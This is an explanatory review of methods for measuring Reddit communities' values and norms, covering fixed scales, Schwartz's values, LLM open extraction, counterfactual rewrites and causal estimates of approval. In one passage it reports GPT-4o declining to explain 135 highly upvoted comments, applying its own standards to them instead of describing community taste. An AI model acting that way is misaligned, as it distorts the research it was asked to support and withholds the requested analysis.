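There are three common ways to choose the traits. Researchers can fix a few scales in advance, such as politeness and humour, and rate every comment on them. They can borrow a general list of human values from psychology. Or they can use open extraction, in which a language model names whatever traits it finds.

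| Approach | Comparability | Coverage | Whose categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scales set in advance | High, since every subreddit gets a number on the same scale | Only traits the researcher thought of | The researcher's |
| General theory of values | High in principle, even with surveys outside Reddit | Broad human motives, but not qualities like accuracy or brevity | The psychologist's |
| Open extraction | Low, since labels depend on the model, the prompt and the grouping | Widest, though rare traits can drop out | The model's, and those of whoever groups its labels |

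### Scales set in advance

Park and colleagues chose six scales, including politeness and humour. Using the same scales everywhere lets a researcher say that one subreddit welcomes more humour than another. But the researcher must already suspect what matters. A politeness scale wouldn't have revealed that moderators of r/askscience removed personal anecdotes, which Chandrasekharan and colleagues found by reading the removed comments.

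A scale can also sound reasonable but have little to do with what a community rewards. Earlier researchers built classifiers for supportiveness, agreement and politeness, which together are supposed to measure "prosocial" behaviour. Goyal and colleagues combined the three into one measure and tested it on 80 subreddits. For each subreddit, they took up to 2,500 comments with Reddit scores in the top 5% and the same number from the bottom 70%, then checked whether the more prosocial comments were more often in the top group.

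More prosocial comments had lower odds of a high score in most subreddits where the relationship between prosociality and score was statistically significant (76% in 2016 and 82% in 2022). Exceptions included r/aww (a forum for cute pictures) and r/science, where prosocial comments had much higher odds in 2016. Finding this pattern required a fixed scale, because a researcher who only collects the traits of popular comments can't discover that a community is indifferent to politeness or dislikes it.

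Communities measured on the same scale may also have different standards. Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *The Language of Approval*, measured more than 100 features of Reddit posts, such as readability and the share of sentences that were questions. They then trained models to predict from these features which posts would score highly. A single model for all 100 subreddits had an AUC of 0.65, while separate models for each subreddit averaged 0.73. The prosociality score alone had an AUC of only 0.57.

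### Schwartz's ten basic values

A researcher can use a list of values that psychologists have already tested instead of devising new scales. In *Basic Human Values*, Shalom Schwartz identifies ten values that he says people in all cultures recognise. He uses "values" to mean goals that apply across many situations and guide people's lives, and that people rank differently.

The values form a circle in which neighbours have compatible motives and opposites tend to conflict. Openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) lies opposite conservation (security, conformity and tradition), and self-enhancement (achievement and power) lies opposite self-transcendence (benevolence and universalism). Hedonism falls between openness to change and self-enhancement. According to Schwartz (2022), people everywhere experience conflict between these opposing groups.

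In *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities* (2024), Borenstein, Arora and colleagues looked for the ten values on Reddit. The table lists the values in their order around the circle, with some of the subreddits where each came up most.

| Value | What it aims at | Subreddits where it came up most |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and acting for oneself | r/DebateReligion, r/antidepressants |
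| Stimulation | Novelty, excitement and challenge | r/Hobbies, r/NailArt |
| Hedonism | One's own pleasure | r/FreeCompliments |
| Achievement | Success by society's standards | r/resumes, r/xboxachievements |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | r/geopolitics, r/dividends |
| Security | A safe and stable society and life | r/worldevents, r/CombatFootage |
| Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking social expectations | r/HOA, r/BadNeighbors |
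| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | r/AskAPriest, r/atheism |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to | r/Adoption, r/Petloss |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | r/AskFeminists, r/climatechange |

The main attraction of this list is that a researcher who scores a subreddit on it can, in principle, compare the scores with earlier results. Schwartz (2012) notes that his theory had led to hundreds of studies in two decades, most of which used the ten values or the four groups.

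Schwartz's ten values are personal values. For whole cultures, *Schwartz Value Theory* (2015) describes a different set, arranged on three dimensions with opposing ends. Borenstein and colleagues still consider the ten suitable for communities because they see the framework as a tool for studying populations rather than individuals.

### Looking for Schwartz's values on Reddit

Borenstein and colleagues started with posts and comments from January to August 2022 and discarded those with fewer than ten words or fewer than ten upvotes. They also excluded small subreddits and took at most 1,000 texts from each of the rest. This left nearly nine million texts from 11,616 subreddits.

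They used two classifiers. The first estimates the probability that a text expresses each value, favourably or not, so "I never went to church" counts as expressing tradition. If the probability is above 0.5, the second estimates whether the text is for or against the value. Averaging the results gives each subreddit twenty numbers, ten for how strongly the values feature in its discussions and ten for its stance on them.

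Both classifiers learned from labelled scenarios and arguments, so the researchers had to check that they also worked on Reddit. Random posts rarely express any of the ten values, so labelling a random sample would have produced few useful examples. Three of the researchers instead ranked sets of three texts by how much they expressed a given value. Each set had one text that the first classifier had given a high probability, one medium and one low. The annotators' rankings had an average correlation of 0.63 with each other, and the classifier's had a correlation of 0.51 with their combined ranking. This was a fairly easy test because the three texts were meant to be far apart. The classifier also made some odd mistakes, such as assigning a high probability of the value of power to a question about favourite songs to perform live.

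For the second classifier, two annotators marked 200 texts as for a value, against it or neither. Their agreement was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.47 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The classifier's F1 was 0.72 against the labels they settled on after discussing their disagreements, counting only texts that took a side. The results varied a lot by value. For self-direction the kappa was −0.27, meaning the annotators agreed less often than chance would predict, so a subreddit's measured stance on that value deserves little trust.

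Some findings are unsurprising. Values featured heavily in r/changemyview and hardly at all in r/crystalgrowing. Subreddits with similar descriptions or overlapping members had more similar values than random pairs. r/vegan, r/Feminism and r/MensRights were all strongly against conformity. More surprisingly, r/religion and r/monarchism were both found to oppose tradition.

The last column of the table suggests that a forum's subject may explain results like these, since it can bring up a value whether or not members hold it. r/HOA is about homeowners' associations, so its members discuss conformity, and r/xboxachievements is about achievements in video games. People in r/monarchism may mention tradition mostly to complain about how others treat it.

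The comparison with surveys gave mixed results. People discussed tradition more in subreddits for US states where surveys found more conservatives (a correlation of 0.55) and more religious people (0.63). These figures come from the first classifier, which ignores stance, so they don't show whether people favoured tradition. Across 32 countries, the values inferred from Reddit had an average correlation of −0.03 with those from questionnaires. Reddit users may differ from survey respondents, and people may express different values in an argument than on a questionnaire. Researchers therefore can't assume that using Schwartz's list makes Reddit data comparable with surveys.

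The list also leaves out too much for a study of norms. It has no entry for accuracy, so it can't describe the objection to anecdotes on r/askscience. Members of r/crystalgrowing express few of the ten values, but they could still have firm expectations about how to post a photograph.

### Readers see different values in the same text

People can disagree about which values a text expresses even when they use the same list. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) trained 1,079 Americans and had them rate 5,211 posts from X on a later, 19-value version of Schwartz's list. On average, two people's ratings of the same post had a rank correlation of only 0.20. GPT-4o's agreement with people was slightly lower, at 0.165.

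This measure understates agreement. If two readers each see one value in a post but pick different ones, their correlation is about −0.05, although they agree that the other 17 are absent. It also excludes posts in which a reader sees no values. But some of the disagreement is real. For 8 of the 19 values, how strongly people held the value themselves predicted whether they saw it in posts.

Agreement is higher on clearer texts. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), two people independently chose the same main value for 62% of short Russian texts, but these were all texts whose main value two language models had already agreed on.

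A model may still be a good substitute for the average reader. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) used Epstein and colleagues' data and found that a language model's ratings were closer to the average than a typical person's. But the average American reader of X may not understand a subreddit's posts the way its members do.

Researchers can also combine several theories. *Alexandria* (2025) offers a library of values from six value systems, which widens coverage but still limits them to values that someone has already listed.

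### Letting a model name the values

Open extraction starts without a list. Goyal and colleagues used it to find out what Reddit communities reward:

1. They began with the 100 subreddits from the 2018 study of removals, using comments from 2016–17 (which they call 2016) and from 2022. They left out comments by bots and moderators, and any that moderators or authors had removed.
2. For each subreddit and period, they drew 100 random comments with scores in the top 5%, along with the comment each was replying to. Some subreddits were banned or had too few suitable comments, which left 80 subreddits and 16,000 comments.
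3. They gave GPT-4o the subreddit's description and both comments, told it that the reply had received many upvotes, and asked for one to three keywords that might explain why. It could answer "N/A" if it thought the reply should have been downvoted.
4. They also gave it the keywords it had already used and told it to reuse them where possible. It produced 249 different keywords for 2016 and 393 for 2022.
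5. They converted the keywords into embeddings and grouped similar ones into 100 clusters for each period. GPT-4o gave each cluster a one-word label.
6. They regrouped the clusters by hand where needed, which produced 64 values for 2016 and 72 for 2022. Both totals include "N/A", so there are really 63 and 71.

A value counted as macro if it appeared in at least 75% of the subreddits, meso if it appeared in 25% to 75%, and micro if it appeared in fewer. Humour and "relatable" were macro in both periods, and "concise" was macro only in 2016. Most other values were micro, such as resilience, which appeared in seven subreddits in 2022. Nostalgia appeared in 53 subreddits in 2016. Few researchers would think to include a nostalgia scale in advance, so finding it improves coverage.

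The method still depends on the researchers' choices. They decided how many clusters to make and which ones to regroup, and reusing keywords gives extra influence to the comments the model processes first. Differences between the two periods are also hard to interpret because the researchers clustered each period separately. "Concise" fell from macro to meso between 2016 and 2022 with GPT-4o, but stayed macro when the researchers repeated the extraction with Gemma, an open-weight model from Google.

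Gemma's values otherwise closely matched GPT-4o's. All 54 of its values for 2016 are on GPT-4o's list in exactly the same words, including "growth mindset" and "futurism". Two models naming traits from scratch would be unlikely to match this closely, so the two runs may have shared some of the grouping or labelling. If they did, the replication is weaker evidence about whether another model would find the same values by itself.

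### Are the extracted values really there?

Two annotators read 160 comments from 2022, two from each subreddit, and judged whether each showed the values GPT-4o had found in it. On average they thought 77% of the values were present. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.61. Leaving out "relatable", which caused the most disagreement, raised it to 0.73. The disagreement over "relatable" matters because GPT-4o applied it to almost half of all comments from that period.

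This check can show that the model reported values that weren't there, but not that it missed others. It also can't show that the values were related to the upvotes.

As further support, Goyal and colleagues cite subreddits where the model didn't find a trait that the rules discourage. "Guidance", which covers constructive advice, didn't appear in r/depression or r/Showerthoughts, both of which restrict advice. But "Guidance" appeared in fewer than a quarter of subreddits, so two picked at random would both lack it more than half the time. Moderators may also have removed advice before anyone collected it.

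The researchers also tested how many of the extracted values the prosociality score could detect. They labelled a comment prosocial if its score was at least one standard deviation above the mean, then calculated the share of comments showing each value that received this label. The share was below a quarter for about 82% of the values. Even among comments that GPT-4o had labelled "prosociality", the score identified only 46% on average.

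The 82% depends heavily on the cutoff. If the scores were roughly bell-shaped, only about a sixth of all comments would be above it, so a value unrelated to prosociality would fail automatically. There is also no reason to expect a measure of supportiveness, agreement and politeness to detect "historical context". The result is good evidence that communities reward more than prosocial behaviour, but it provides little evidence of how well the measure detects prosocial behaviour.

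### Comparison with what people say they value

Goyal and colleagues compared their list of values with two lists from surveys, one of Reddit users and one of moderators. Their values matched 11 of the 29 subcategories on the users' list and 14 of the 21 attributes on the moderators' list. The users' list includes subcategories that no single comment could reveal, such as a community's size and technical features. Without them, the match was 11 of 18.

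Many of the other gaps have a similar explanation. A model can't recognise support for newcomers, for example, unless it knows who is new. Giving it members' posting histories and the subreddit's rules would probably help. The researchers matched the lists by hand, and broad labels such as "quality" and "engagement" are easy to match with an item on another list.

Rare topics can also disappear when researchers build categories from the data. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) built a list of AI harms from Reddit posts, without starting from an existing one. Its list fully covered 13 of the 24 categories on an expert list, partly covered eight and missed three. Some posts discussed the harms it covered poorly or missed, but there were too few to form their own categories. A norm that rarely comes up could disappear from a list of community values in the same way.

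### When the model disagrees with the voters

GPT-4o answered "N/A" for 135 of the 16,000 comments, even though each of the 135 had a score in its community's top 5%. Goyal and colleagues sorted the model's explanations into six categories: offensive language (58 comments), personal attacks (25), and comments that were off-topic, low in effort, insensitive or divisive.

A study of what communities value should treat these as evidence about the communities. The model instead judged them by its own standards, as the prompt had invited it to. Goyal and colleagues suggest that safety training makes models reluctant to say anything positive about controversial content. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) mentions a related risk, that categories built from data can reproduce social and cultural biases in a model's training data.

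The 135 cases are under 1% of the comments, but they may be some of the most informative, because they show where a community's taste differs from ordinary good manners. In a forum where members enjoy insulting each other, "N/A" leaves out the norm the researcher is looking for. The model may also give some cruel comments flattering labels such as "humour", and these cases are harder to spot. Asking the model to describe a comment without judging whether it deserved its votes would remove one cause of the problem, though the model might still choose flattering words.

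### Looking only at popular comments

Open extraction in this form also lacks a comparison group of ignored comments. GPT-4o labelled 4,064 of the 8,000 popular comments from 2016 as humorous, but if about half of the ignored comments were humorous too, humour would not explain the votes. The prompt makes this worse by telling the model that a comment was popular and asking why, which encourages it to find something good in almost any comment.

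r/askscience is a good example. Humour appeared in all 80 subreddits in 2016 and in all but r/legaladvice in 2022, so r/askscience counts as valuing humour in both periods, despite its written rule against jokes. Some popular comments there may well be funny, but a researcher would need to know how jokes do compared with serious answers.

*The Language of Approval* makes this kind of comparison between posts in the top quarter of scores and posts from the same subreddit and day that scored in the bottom half, accounting for each author's record. Readable posts were more likely to score highly, and posts full of questions were less likely to. Several values from the open extraction study, including "historical context", "philosophical" and "dissent", either did not predict high scores or had a slightly negative association with them.

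This is a reason to doubt those values, but it doesn't test them directly, because the features were mostly word counts and measures of style, none of which directly measures historical context, and the earlier study looked at comments, not posts. A better test would mix popular and ignored comments, hide their scores, and have a model rate every comment on each extracted value. The values would then serve as fixed scales drawn from the community's own comments.

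## Measuring a trait and isolating its effect on approval

If jokes in a subreddit score higher than serious answers, members may be rewarding humour. But jokes might also score higher because people make them mostly under popular posts or early in a discussion, or because well-known members make most of them. The post's popularity, the comment's timing and the author's reputation would then be confounders, which affect a comment's score and tend to occur together with the trait a researcher is studying.

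Confounders such as timing can matter a great deal on Reddit. In *Cats and Captions vs. Creators and the Clock* (2017), posts submitted at 6 a.m. had a mean score of around 64, and those submitted at 7 a.m. had a mean of around 93. *Content Quality vs. Attention Allocation* (2024), a study of peer support for mental health, found that comments from the first half hour after a post were of lower quality than those from the next half hour, but that earlier comments tended to get more upvotes. Any trait typical of early comments could therefore look like one that members reward. *The Impact of Crowds on News Engagement* (2017) identifies the author's popularity and differences between communities as further confounders.

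One way to avoid confounders is to compare different wordings of the same content. *The effect of wording on message propagation* (2014) compared tweets by the same person that linked to the same page. *The anatomy of Reddit* (2018), a review, describes research on images resubmitted to Reddit about eight times each. Submissions with "good" titles scored three times as high as those with "bad" ones.

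People rarely post two versions of the same comment in a subreddit, though. A researcher has to create the missing versions or adjust statistically for the differences between real comments. Park and colleagues create them with a method called ValueScope. Goyal and colleagues, who study posts in *The Language of Approval*, adjust statistically.

### Choosing the scales

Park and colleagues had GPT-4 sort the top 5,000 subreddits into 30 topics, such as politics and finance, and then identified the traits that stood out in each topic. People who knew the subreddits helped narrow these down to six norm scales:

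- rude to polite
- toxic to supportive
- genuine to sarcastic
- serious to humorous
- casual to formal
- concise to verbose

Each scale runs between two opposites, because a scale that measured only politeness would give an insult and a plain factual answer the same low score, although readers would react to them very differently.

Park and colleagues applied the scales to 13 subreddits about gender, politics, science and finance. The choice of traits started from GPT-4's general knowledge of Reddit, which favours broad traits of tone over the peculiarities of a single forum. They mention optimism, empathy and confidence as traits they left out.

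### Placing a comment on a scale

The simplest way to measure formality would be to ask a language model to rate each comment from 1 to 9. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) found that models asked for ratings like this tend to use only a few of the numbers. When rating how negative campaign adverts were, for example, Llama-3.3-70B gave most of them a 1 or an 8. Different models also bunched their ratings around different numbers.

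Park and colleagues used comparisons instead, which only require a model to decide which of two comments has more of a trait:

1. GPT-3.5 gave comments a rough rating from 1 to 5. The researchers drew ten comments per rating from each subreddit, so that the sample covered the whole scale.
2. For each topic and trait, GPT-4 compared 1,250 pairs of these comments and picked, for instance, the more formal one.
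3. The researchers trained a small classifier to reproduce GPT-4's choices. They needed 20 classifiers, one for each combination of four topics and five traits. For verbosity they simply counted characters.
4. Each classifier compared at least 20 million random pairs, with every comment appearing in at least 30. A comment's position on the scale is its win rate, the share of its comparisons in which the classifier picked it.

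The classifiers were needed mainly because of cost. Park and colleagues estimate that each GPT-4 comparison cost 3.75 cents, so 20 million comparisons for a single topic and trait would have cost $750,000.

Suppose that four people answer a question about why the sky is blue, and a classifier compares every pair of answers for formality:

| Invented comment | Comparisons won | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
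| "idk, scattering lol" | 0 of 3 | 0 |
| "its rayleigh scattering basically" | 1 of 3 | 0.33 |
| "It's Rayleigh scattering." | 2 of 3 | 0.67 |
| "The cause is Rayleigh scattering, which affects blue light more than red." | 3 of 3 | 1 |

If the classifier wrongly picked the second comment over the third, the two would swap scores. One error makes much less difference in a pool of thousands of comments.

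Win rates show the order of comments but not how far apart they are. The last comment would still score 1 if it were as formal as a textbook. The scores also depend on which other comments are in the pool. The score of "idk, scattering lol" would rise from 0 to 0.25 if a fifth person posted something even more casual. The classifiers compared comments within a topic, so a formality score of 0.6 in a science subreddit doesn't mean the same as 0.6 in a finance subreddit.

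Park and colleagues prove that win rates preserve the true order of the comments, but the proof assumes that the classifier compares every pair and never makes a mistake. With only 30 comparisons per comment, the score of a comment in the middle of the scale would typically be off by about 0.09 because of which others it happened to be compared with. This error hardly matters for an average over thousands of comments, but it makes any single comment's score imprecise.

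The Bradley–Terry model, which Licht and colleagues use, takes account of the opponents. It gives each text a position z and assumes that:

P(text i beats text j) = e^z_i / (e^z_i + e^z_j)

A computer then finds the positions that best fit the recorded comparisons. Beating a very formal comment raises a comment's position more than beating a casual one. The distance between two comments' positions determines how likely one is to beat the other.

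### How accurate are the positions?

To test the classifiers, Park and colleagues had three people who knew the subreddits compare 450 pairs of comments on each of the five traits. Their agreement was moderate, with an average Fleiss's kappa of 0.56. Measured against the majority's choices, GPT-4's average F1 scores ranged from 75.2 to 82.4 across the four topics, and the classifiers' ranged from 74.2 to 83.0. The classifiers were therefore about as good as GPT-4, which was used to train them.

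The averages hide some weak classifiers. The one for humour in science subreddits was right 93% of the time, but the ones for sarcasm were right only 67% of the time in finance and 68% in politics, compared with 50% for guessing. The test also somewhat favoured the classifiers, because the researchers dropped pairs that people found too hard to judge and used accuracy on these same test pairs to choose the final version of each classifier.

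Later work supports training a small model on comparisons. Licht and colleagues found that small models trained on as few as 1,000 pairs could match or beat much larger models that were only prompted. Park and colleagues trained each of their classifiers on 1,000 pairs and kept another 250 for checking. However, Licht and colleagues used human-labelled pairs drawn from campaign adverts, survey answers and congressional statements. Their trained models also give each text a score directly, which would have made the 20 million comparisons unnecessary.

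For researchers with no training data, Licht and colleagues recommend prompting the model for a rating and averaging the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. If a model gives a 60% probability to a rating of 8 and 40% to a rating of 6, the text scores 7.2. This method did at least as well as prompting for comparisons.

### Rewriting a comment in five ways

Measuring where real comments fall on a scale doesn't remove the confounders. Park and colleagues also found that real comments are unevenly spread. Most comments in r/shittyaskscience are sarcastic and most in r/askscience are serious, so each community has few comments of the opposite kind for comparison.

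They therefore made counterfactual rewrites, versions of a comment that differ from the original in one trait. They gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, 50,000 comments from each subreddit, each with the title of the post it replied to. For each trait, the model wrote five versions of the comment, such as very toxic, somewhat toxic, neutral, somewhat supportive and very supportive. They described the levels in the prompt and told the model to keep the meaning the same.

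Filtering removed 33% of the results. The researchers discarded:

- comments that people had edited, that contained only a link, or that replied to a post with images or video
- refusals, exact copies, and text with leftover phrases such as "My answer:"
- text that a language model trained on Reddit conversations rated as extremely improbable
- text whose meaning was too far from the original's, according to a similarity measure based on embeddings

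The third filter was loose. It measured perplexity, which is higher for less probable texts, and kept anything within one standard deviation of the average for real comments. That average was 2,747 and the standard deviation was 6,860, so the lower limit was below zero and only very improbable texts, with a perplexity above 9,607, could fail.

Three people familiar with each topic then rated five pairs of originals and rewrites from each subreddit, for 195 ratings in all. They judged the two versions to have at least roughly the same meaning in 86% of the ratings.

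| Raters' judgement | Originals | Rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| At least somewhat fluent | 94% | 96% |
| Written by a person | 81% | 50% |
| Could appear in the subreddit | 91% | 71% |

The rewrites read smoothly, but many seemed out of place. The problem was worst in politics subreddits, where raters thought that 58% of rewrites could appear there and only 13% were written by a person, compared with 91% and 78% in science subreddits. Raters said in interviews that being "politically correct" made a rewrite recognizable as machine-written. If members of a political subreddit dislike that tone, they might reject a more polite rewrite because of the tone rather than the politeness.

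The researchers also checked whether 1,560 rewrites had moved in the intended direction. GPT-4o classified 90% as successful, while their own classifiers agreed in 80% of cases overall and 64% for sarcasm. The researchers measure each rewrite with the classifier instead of assuming that the model followed its instructions, which limits the harm from failed rewrites. For sarcasm, though, the classifier may be causing the disagreement, in which case its measurements of the rewrites are wrong too.

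### Predicting the votes

Nobody posted the rewrites on Reddit, so they have no scores. Park and colleagues estimated the scores with a preference predictor, a model trained on a subreddit's past votes. They started from DialogRPT, which was trained on 133 million pairs of responses chosen to limit confounding (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2020, *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data*). They then fine-tuned a separate copy for each subreddit on comments from 2019 to 2023 that replied directly to a post. They trained each copy to predict the logarithm of the score so that a few very popular comments wouldn't dominate the training.

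To test the predictors, the researchers took random pairs of real comments and checked whether the model gave the higher prediction to the one with the higher score. They tried giving it different amounts of information:

| Information given to the predictor | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Comment | 61.7% |
| Comment and post title | 66.1% |
| Comment, post title and time | 73.9% |
| Comment, post title, time and author | 73.5% |

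They used the third version. Its accuracy ranged from 67.3% in r/libertarian to 80.8% in r/askwomen.

The predictor may be less accurate at judging rewrites than the 73.9% suggests. A comment and its rewrite have the same post and time, so the predictor has to distinguish them by their text, and text alone gave an accuracy of only 61.7%. That figure is also inexact, because some of the errors on random pairs come from differences in timing, which can't affect a comparison between a comment and its rewrite. A better test would use pairs of real comments posted under the same post at about the same time.

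### Crediting the change to one trait

Park and colleagues illustrate the final step with the comment "ty!" and a more formal rewrite, "thank you". The formality score rises from 0.2 to 0.4. With the post and time unchanged, the predicted approval score rises from 2 to 5, so they attribute the 3-point increase to the 0.2 increase in formality. Comparing many such pairs shows how predicted approval changes along the formality scale.

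Both versions express gratitude, so gratitude can't explain the difference. But "thank you" has nine characters and "ty!" has three, which makes the rewrite more verbose on the researchers' verbosity scale. It also drops the exclamation mark and may seem less warm. The 3 points could come from any of these changes.

The prediction could also be wrong. The predictor was trained without deleted comments, so it learned about rudeness mainly from rude comments that stayed up. If moderators delete the worst insults and leave the mild or funny ones, it will underestimate how much members object to insults in general. Its training data also consists of real comments, few of which resemble a very toxic version of a careful r/askscience answer.

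The predictor can still be useful despite being wrong on a quarter of pairs, because random errors largely cancel out over thousands of comments, but systematic errors remain. If the predictor gives lower scores to anything that reads like machine writing, it will penalise rewrites regardless of which trait they were meant to change.

### Rewriting twice

Language models often make unrequested changes when they rewrite text. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) studied in *RATE* how this affects tests of reward models. These models score chatbot answers as a substitute for human judgement, so they do much the same job as a preference predictor.

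In one experiment, researchers added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel. GPT-4o then rewrote the reviews so that those beginning with a vowel began with a consonant, and vice versa. The first letter should make almost no difference to a review's score. But GPT-4o also corrected the typos, so comparing originals with rewrites made it look as if beginning with a vowel lowered the score. The more typos the researchers added, the larger this false effect became.

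They rewrote each review a second time, restoring the original trait, and compared the two rewrites. One misspelt review beginning with "It" scored −7.6. The first rewrite began with "Great" and the second with "It" again, and both scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite wrongly suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points, because that rewrite also removed the typos. Neither rewrite has typos, so their equal scores correctly suggest that the vowel has no effect.

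Park and colleagues compare originals with single rewrites, so their results may contain this kind of bias. If Llama corrects the spelling while adding a joke, they would mistake the effect of the better spelling for an effect of humour. They could reduce the problem without generating new text, because they already have up to five rewrites of each comment for every trait. Comparing the somewhat toxic version with the somewhat supportive one, for example, would cancel out any incidental changes that Llama makes in both.

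Reber and colleagues' method wouldn't cancel out side effects that depend on the direction of the change. For example, a model asked to be very supportive may add exclamation marks and extra sentences that it wouldn't add when asked to be toxic. The method assumes that there are no such differences, and that side effects add the same amount to the score whether or not the trait is present. Even if both assumptions hold, the method measures only how the trait affects the scoring model's score. Whether the trait affects people's approval in the same way depends on how well the model predicts their approval.

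### A trait alone or with its usual company

Traits often occur together in real writing. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, give the example of film scripts, in which humour tends to go with optimism. They call the combined effect of humour and whatever usually accompanies it the natural effect. The isolated effect is the effect of humour when the rest of the text is equally optimistic, and otherwise alike, whether or not humour is present.

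Rewriting is meant to measure the isolated effect, which is the right one for deciding whether a community has a norm about humour itself. But a newcomer wondering how a joke will be received may care more about the natural effect, since the jokes people actually post also have other traits.

To estimate the isolated effect of a trait such as humour from existing texts, a researcher has to describe everything else in them. If the description leaves out optimism, the estimate attributes optimism's effect to humour, which is known as omitted-variable bias. A more detailed description reduces this risk, but it may reveal almost perfectly which texts are funny, leaving hardly any comparable texts without humour. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend checking both how well the description predicts people's reactions and how much overlap remains between texts with and without the trait.

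### Estimating effects from real posts

*The Language of Approval* uses real votes. Goyal and colleagues began with 11 million posts from 100 subreddits between May and September 2020. They used the first two weeks to record how often each author posted, how often moderators removed those posts, and what scores and awards they usually received. They then studied posts from the rest of the period.

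The researchers compared high- and low-scoring posts from the same subreddit and day, with three low-scoring posts for every high-scoring one and about 813,000 posts in all. Within each subreddit, a model estimated each post's chance of a high score from its author's record and the date, ignoring the text. The researchers sorted the posts into ten bands by this estimate to compare posts with similar chances. They discarded bands in which the high- and low-scoring posts still differed too much in author record or date.

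Finally, they fitted a logistic regression, which in simplified form is:

log-odds of a high score = text features + author's record + subreddit and band + day + hour

The regression estimates how the odds of a high score change when one text feature rises by one standard deviation and the other variables in the model stay the same. The result is an odds ratio, the number by which the odds are multiplied. For example, a post with a 25% chance of a high score has odds of 1 to 3. An odds ratio of 1.40 would raise that chance to about 32%, and one of 0.71 would lower it to about 19%.

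| Feature of the post | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Invites broad discussion instead of asking for specific help | 1.43 |
| Easier to read | 1.40 |
| More comparisons, such as "greater" and "best" | 1.03 |
| More tentative words, such as "maybe" | 0.97 |
| More toxic | 0.95 |
| More conjunctions, such as "and" and "whereas" | 0.92 |
| Larger share of sentences that are questions | 0.71 |

Most of the other effects were only a few percent. The largest one, for inviting discussion, should be read with some caution because the researchers didn't define that feature in advance. They found the main dimensions along which the posts' embeddings varied, read the 30 posts at each end of each dimension, and named the difference, using GPT-5 as a check. The effect was therefore measured for a pattern in the embeddings, and "inviting discussion" is an interpretation of that pattern based on 60 extreme examples.

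Accounts less than 90 days old had about 6% lower odds of a high score than established ones, but they gained more from readable writing (1.65 versus 1.40). The study included only authors who had posted during the first two weeks, so none of these newer accounts were posting for the first time.

The results also depended on how approval was measured. Adverbs slightly raised the odds of a high score but lowered the odds of receiving an award, which another user had to pay for. Mentioning money raised the odds of an award but had no clear effect on scores.

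### The assumption behind the odds ratios

Reading these odds ratios as causal effects requires assuming that no omitted variable affects both how people write and how others vote, an assumption Goyal and colleagues acknowledge they can't test. For example, someone who knows a subject well might write more clearly and also have more interesting things to say, so the estimated effect of readability would include some of the effect of knowledge. The writer's past scores capture part of this, but probably not all.

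The study also measured only text, so it doesn't account for pictures. In an artwork forum, a good picture may need only a short, simple title, and voters may be rewarding the picture rather than the title.

The researchers estimated how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to eliminate their main results. They measured strength by partial R², the share of the remaining variation that a factor explains after the model has accounted for the other factors. A hidden factor would need a partial R² of at least 0.15 to eliminate the readability result and at least 0.13 to eliminate the result for questions. The strongest factor they had measured, the author's average past score, reached 0.12. These two results therefore look fairly secure, unless several weaker confounders act together.

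The toxicity result is much less secure, because a hidden factor of only 0.02 would eliminate it. Even the weakest factor reported, the poster's record of removed posts, reached 0.03. The study is therefore weak evidence that toxicity itself reduces a post's votes.

### Where the results differ from what people say

Goyal and colleagues compared their results with two earlier surveys. In one, 212 Reddit users described what they valued in their communities, and about half of what they mentioned concerned content quality. In the other, 115 moderators said what they wanted to encourage, and 46% of them mentioned prosocial behaviour such as civility, about 36% quality, and about 23% participation and discussion.

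The large effect of readability fits the emphasis on quality. The emphasis on civility has less support, since toxicity had a small effect that a weak confounder could explain. The effect could be small even if members disapprove of abuse, because moderators remove much of it, and a trait that seldom appears can't account for much of the difference between high- and low-scoring posts.

The clearest conflict is over discussion. Posts full of questions had about 30% lower odds of a high score, even though asking questions is an obvious way to start a discussion. Posts that invited broad discussion did well, so readers seem to have passed over requests for help in particular. Goyal and colleagues conclude that some ways of trying to start a discussion can backfire.

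A low score may also be a poor measure of what members think of questions. A reader who answers a request for help may not bother to upvote it, and the person asking probably wants an answer more than votes. Members could value a forum where anyone can ask for help and still give most of their upvotes to other things. Goyal and colleagues warn against advising everyone to write for upvotes, because this could discourage people who need help.

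Goyal and colleagues also read the written rules of five subreddits. Most of the rules were about civility, formatting and what people may not post. Almost none dealt with using numbers, comparisons or plans for the future, all of which slightly raised the odds of a high score. They describe these as implicit norms that newcomers have to learn by observation. That seems too strong for effects of 2% or 3%. Readers may like a post slightly better for containing a number, but probably no one thinks people ought to include one or would object to a post without one.

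### What each design can establish

| | Park and colleagues | Goyal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | Predicted by a model | Real |
| Compared with | A rewrite of the same comment | Other people's posts |
| Post, author and timing | The same for both versions | Similar after statistical adjustment |
| What one has to assume | The rewrite changed only one trait, and the predictor reacts as members would | Nothing unrecorded affects both wording and votes |
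| Form of the result | Predicted approval along a scale, for each subreddit | One odds ratio per feature, for all 100 subreddits together |

The last row matters most for studying norms. A single odds ratio can show that more of a trait is better or worse, but not that members like a little sarcasm and dislike a lot. It also averages over communities, so it could be close to 1 if half the subreddits rewarded humour and the other half punished it. Rewrites at five levels, with a separate predictor for each subreddit, can in principle reveal both patterns. *The Language of Approval* is better evidence, though, that a trait affects how people on Reddit actually vote.

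If both designs found the same effect in the same subreddit, the finding would be fairly convincing, because flawed rewrites could bias only the comparison between two versions of a comment, while differences in authors' talent could bias only the study of real posts. These two studies can't be compared directly, because one covers comments and the other posts, and they measure different traits.

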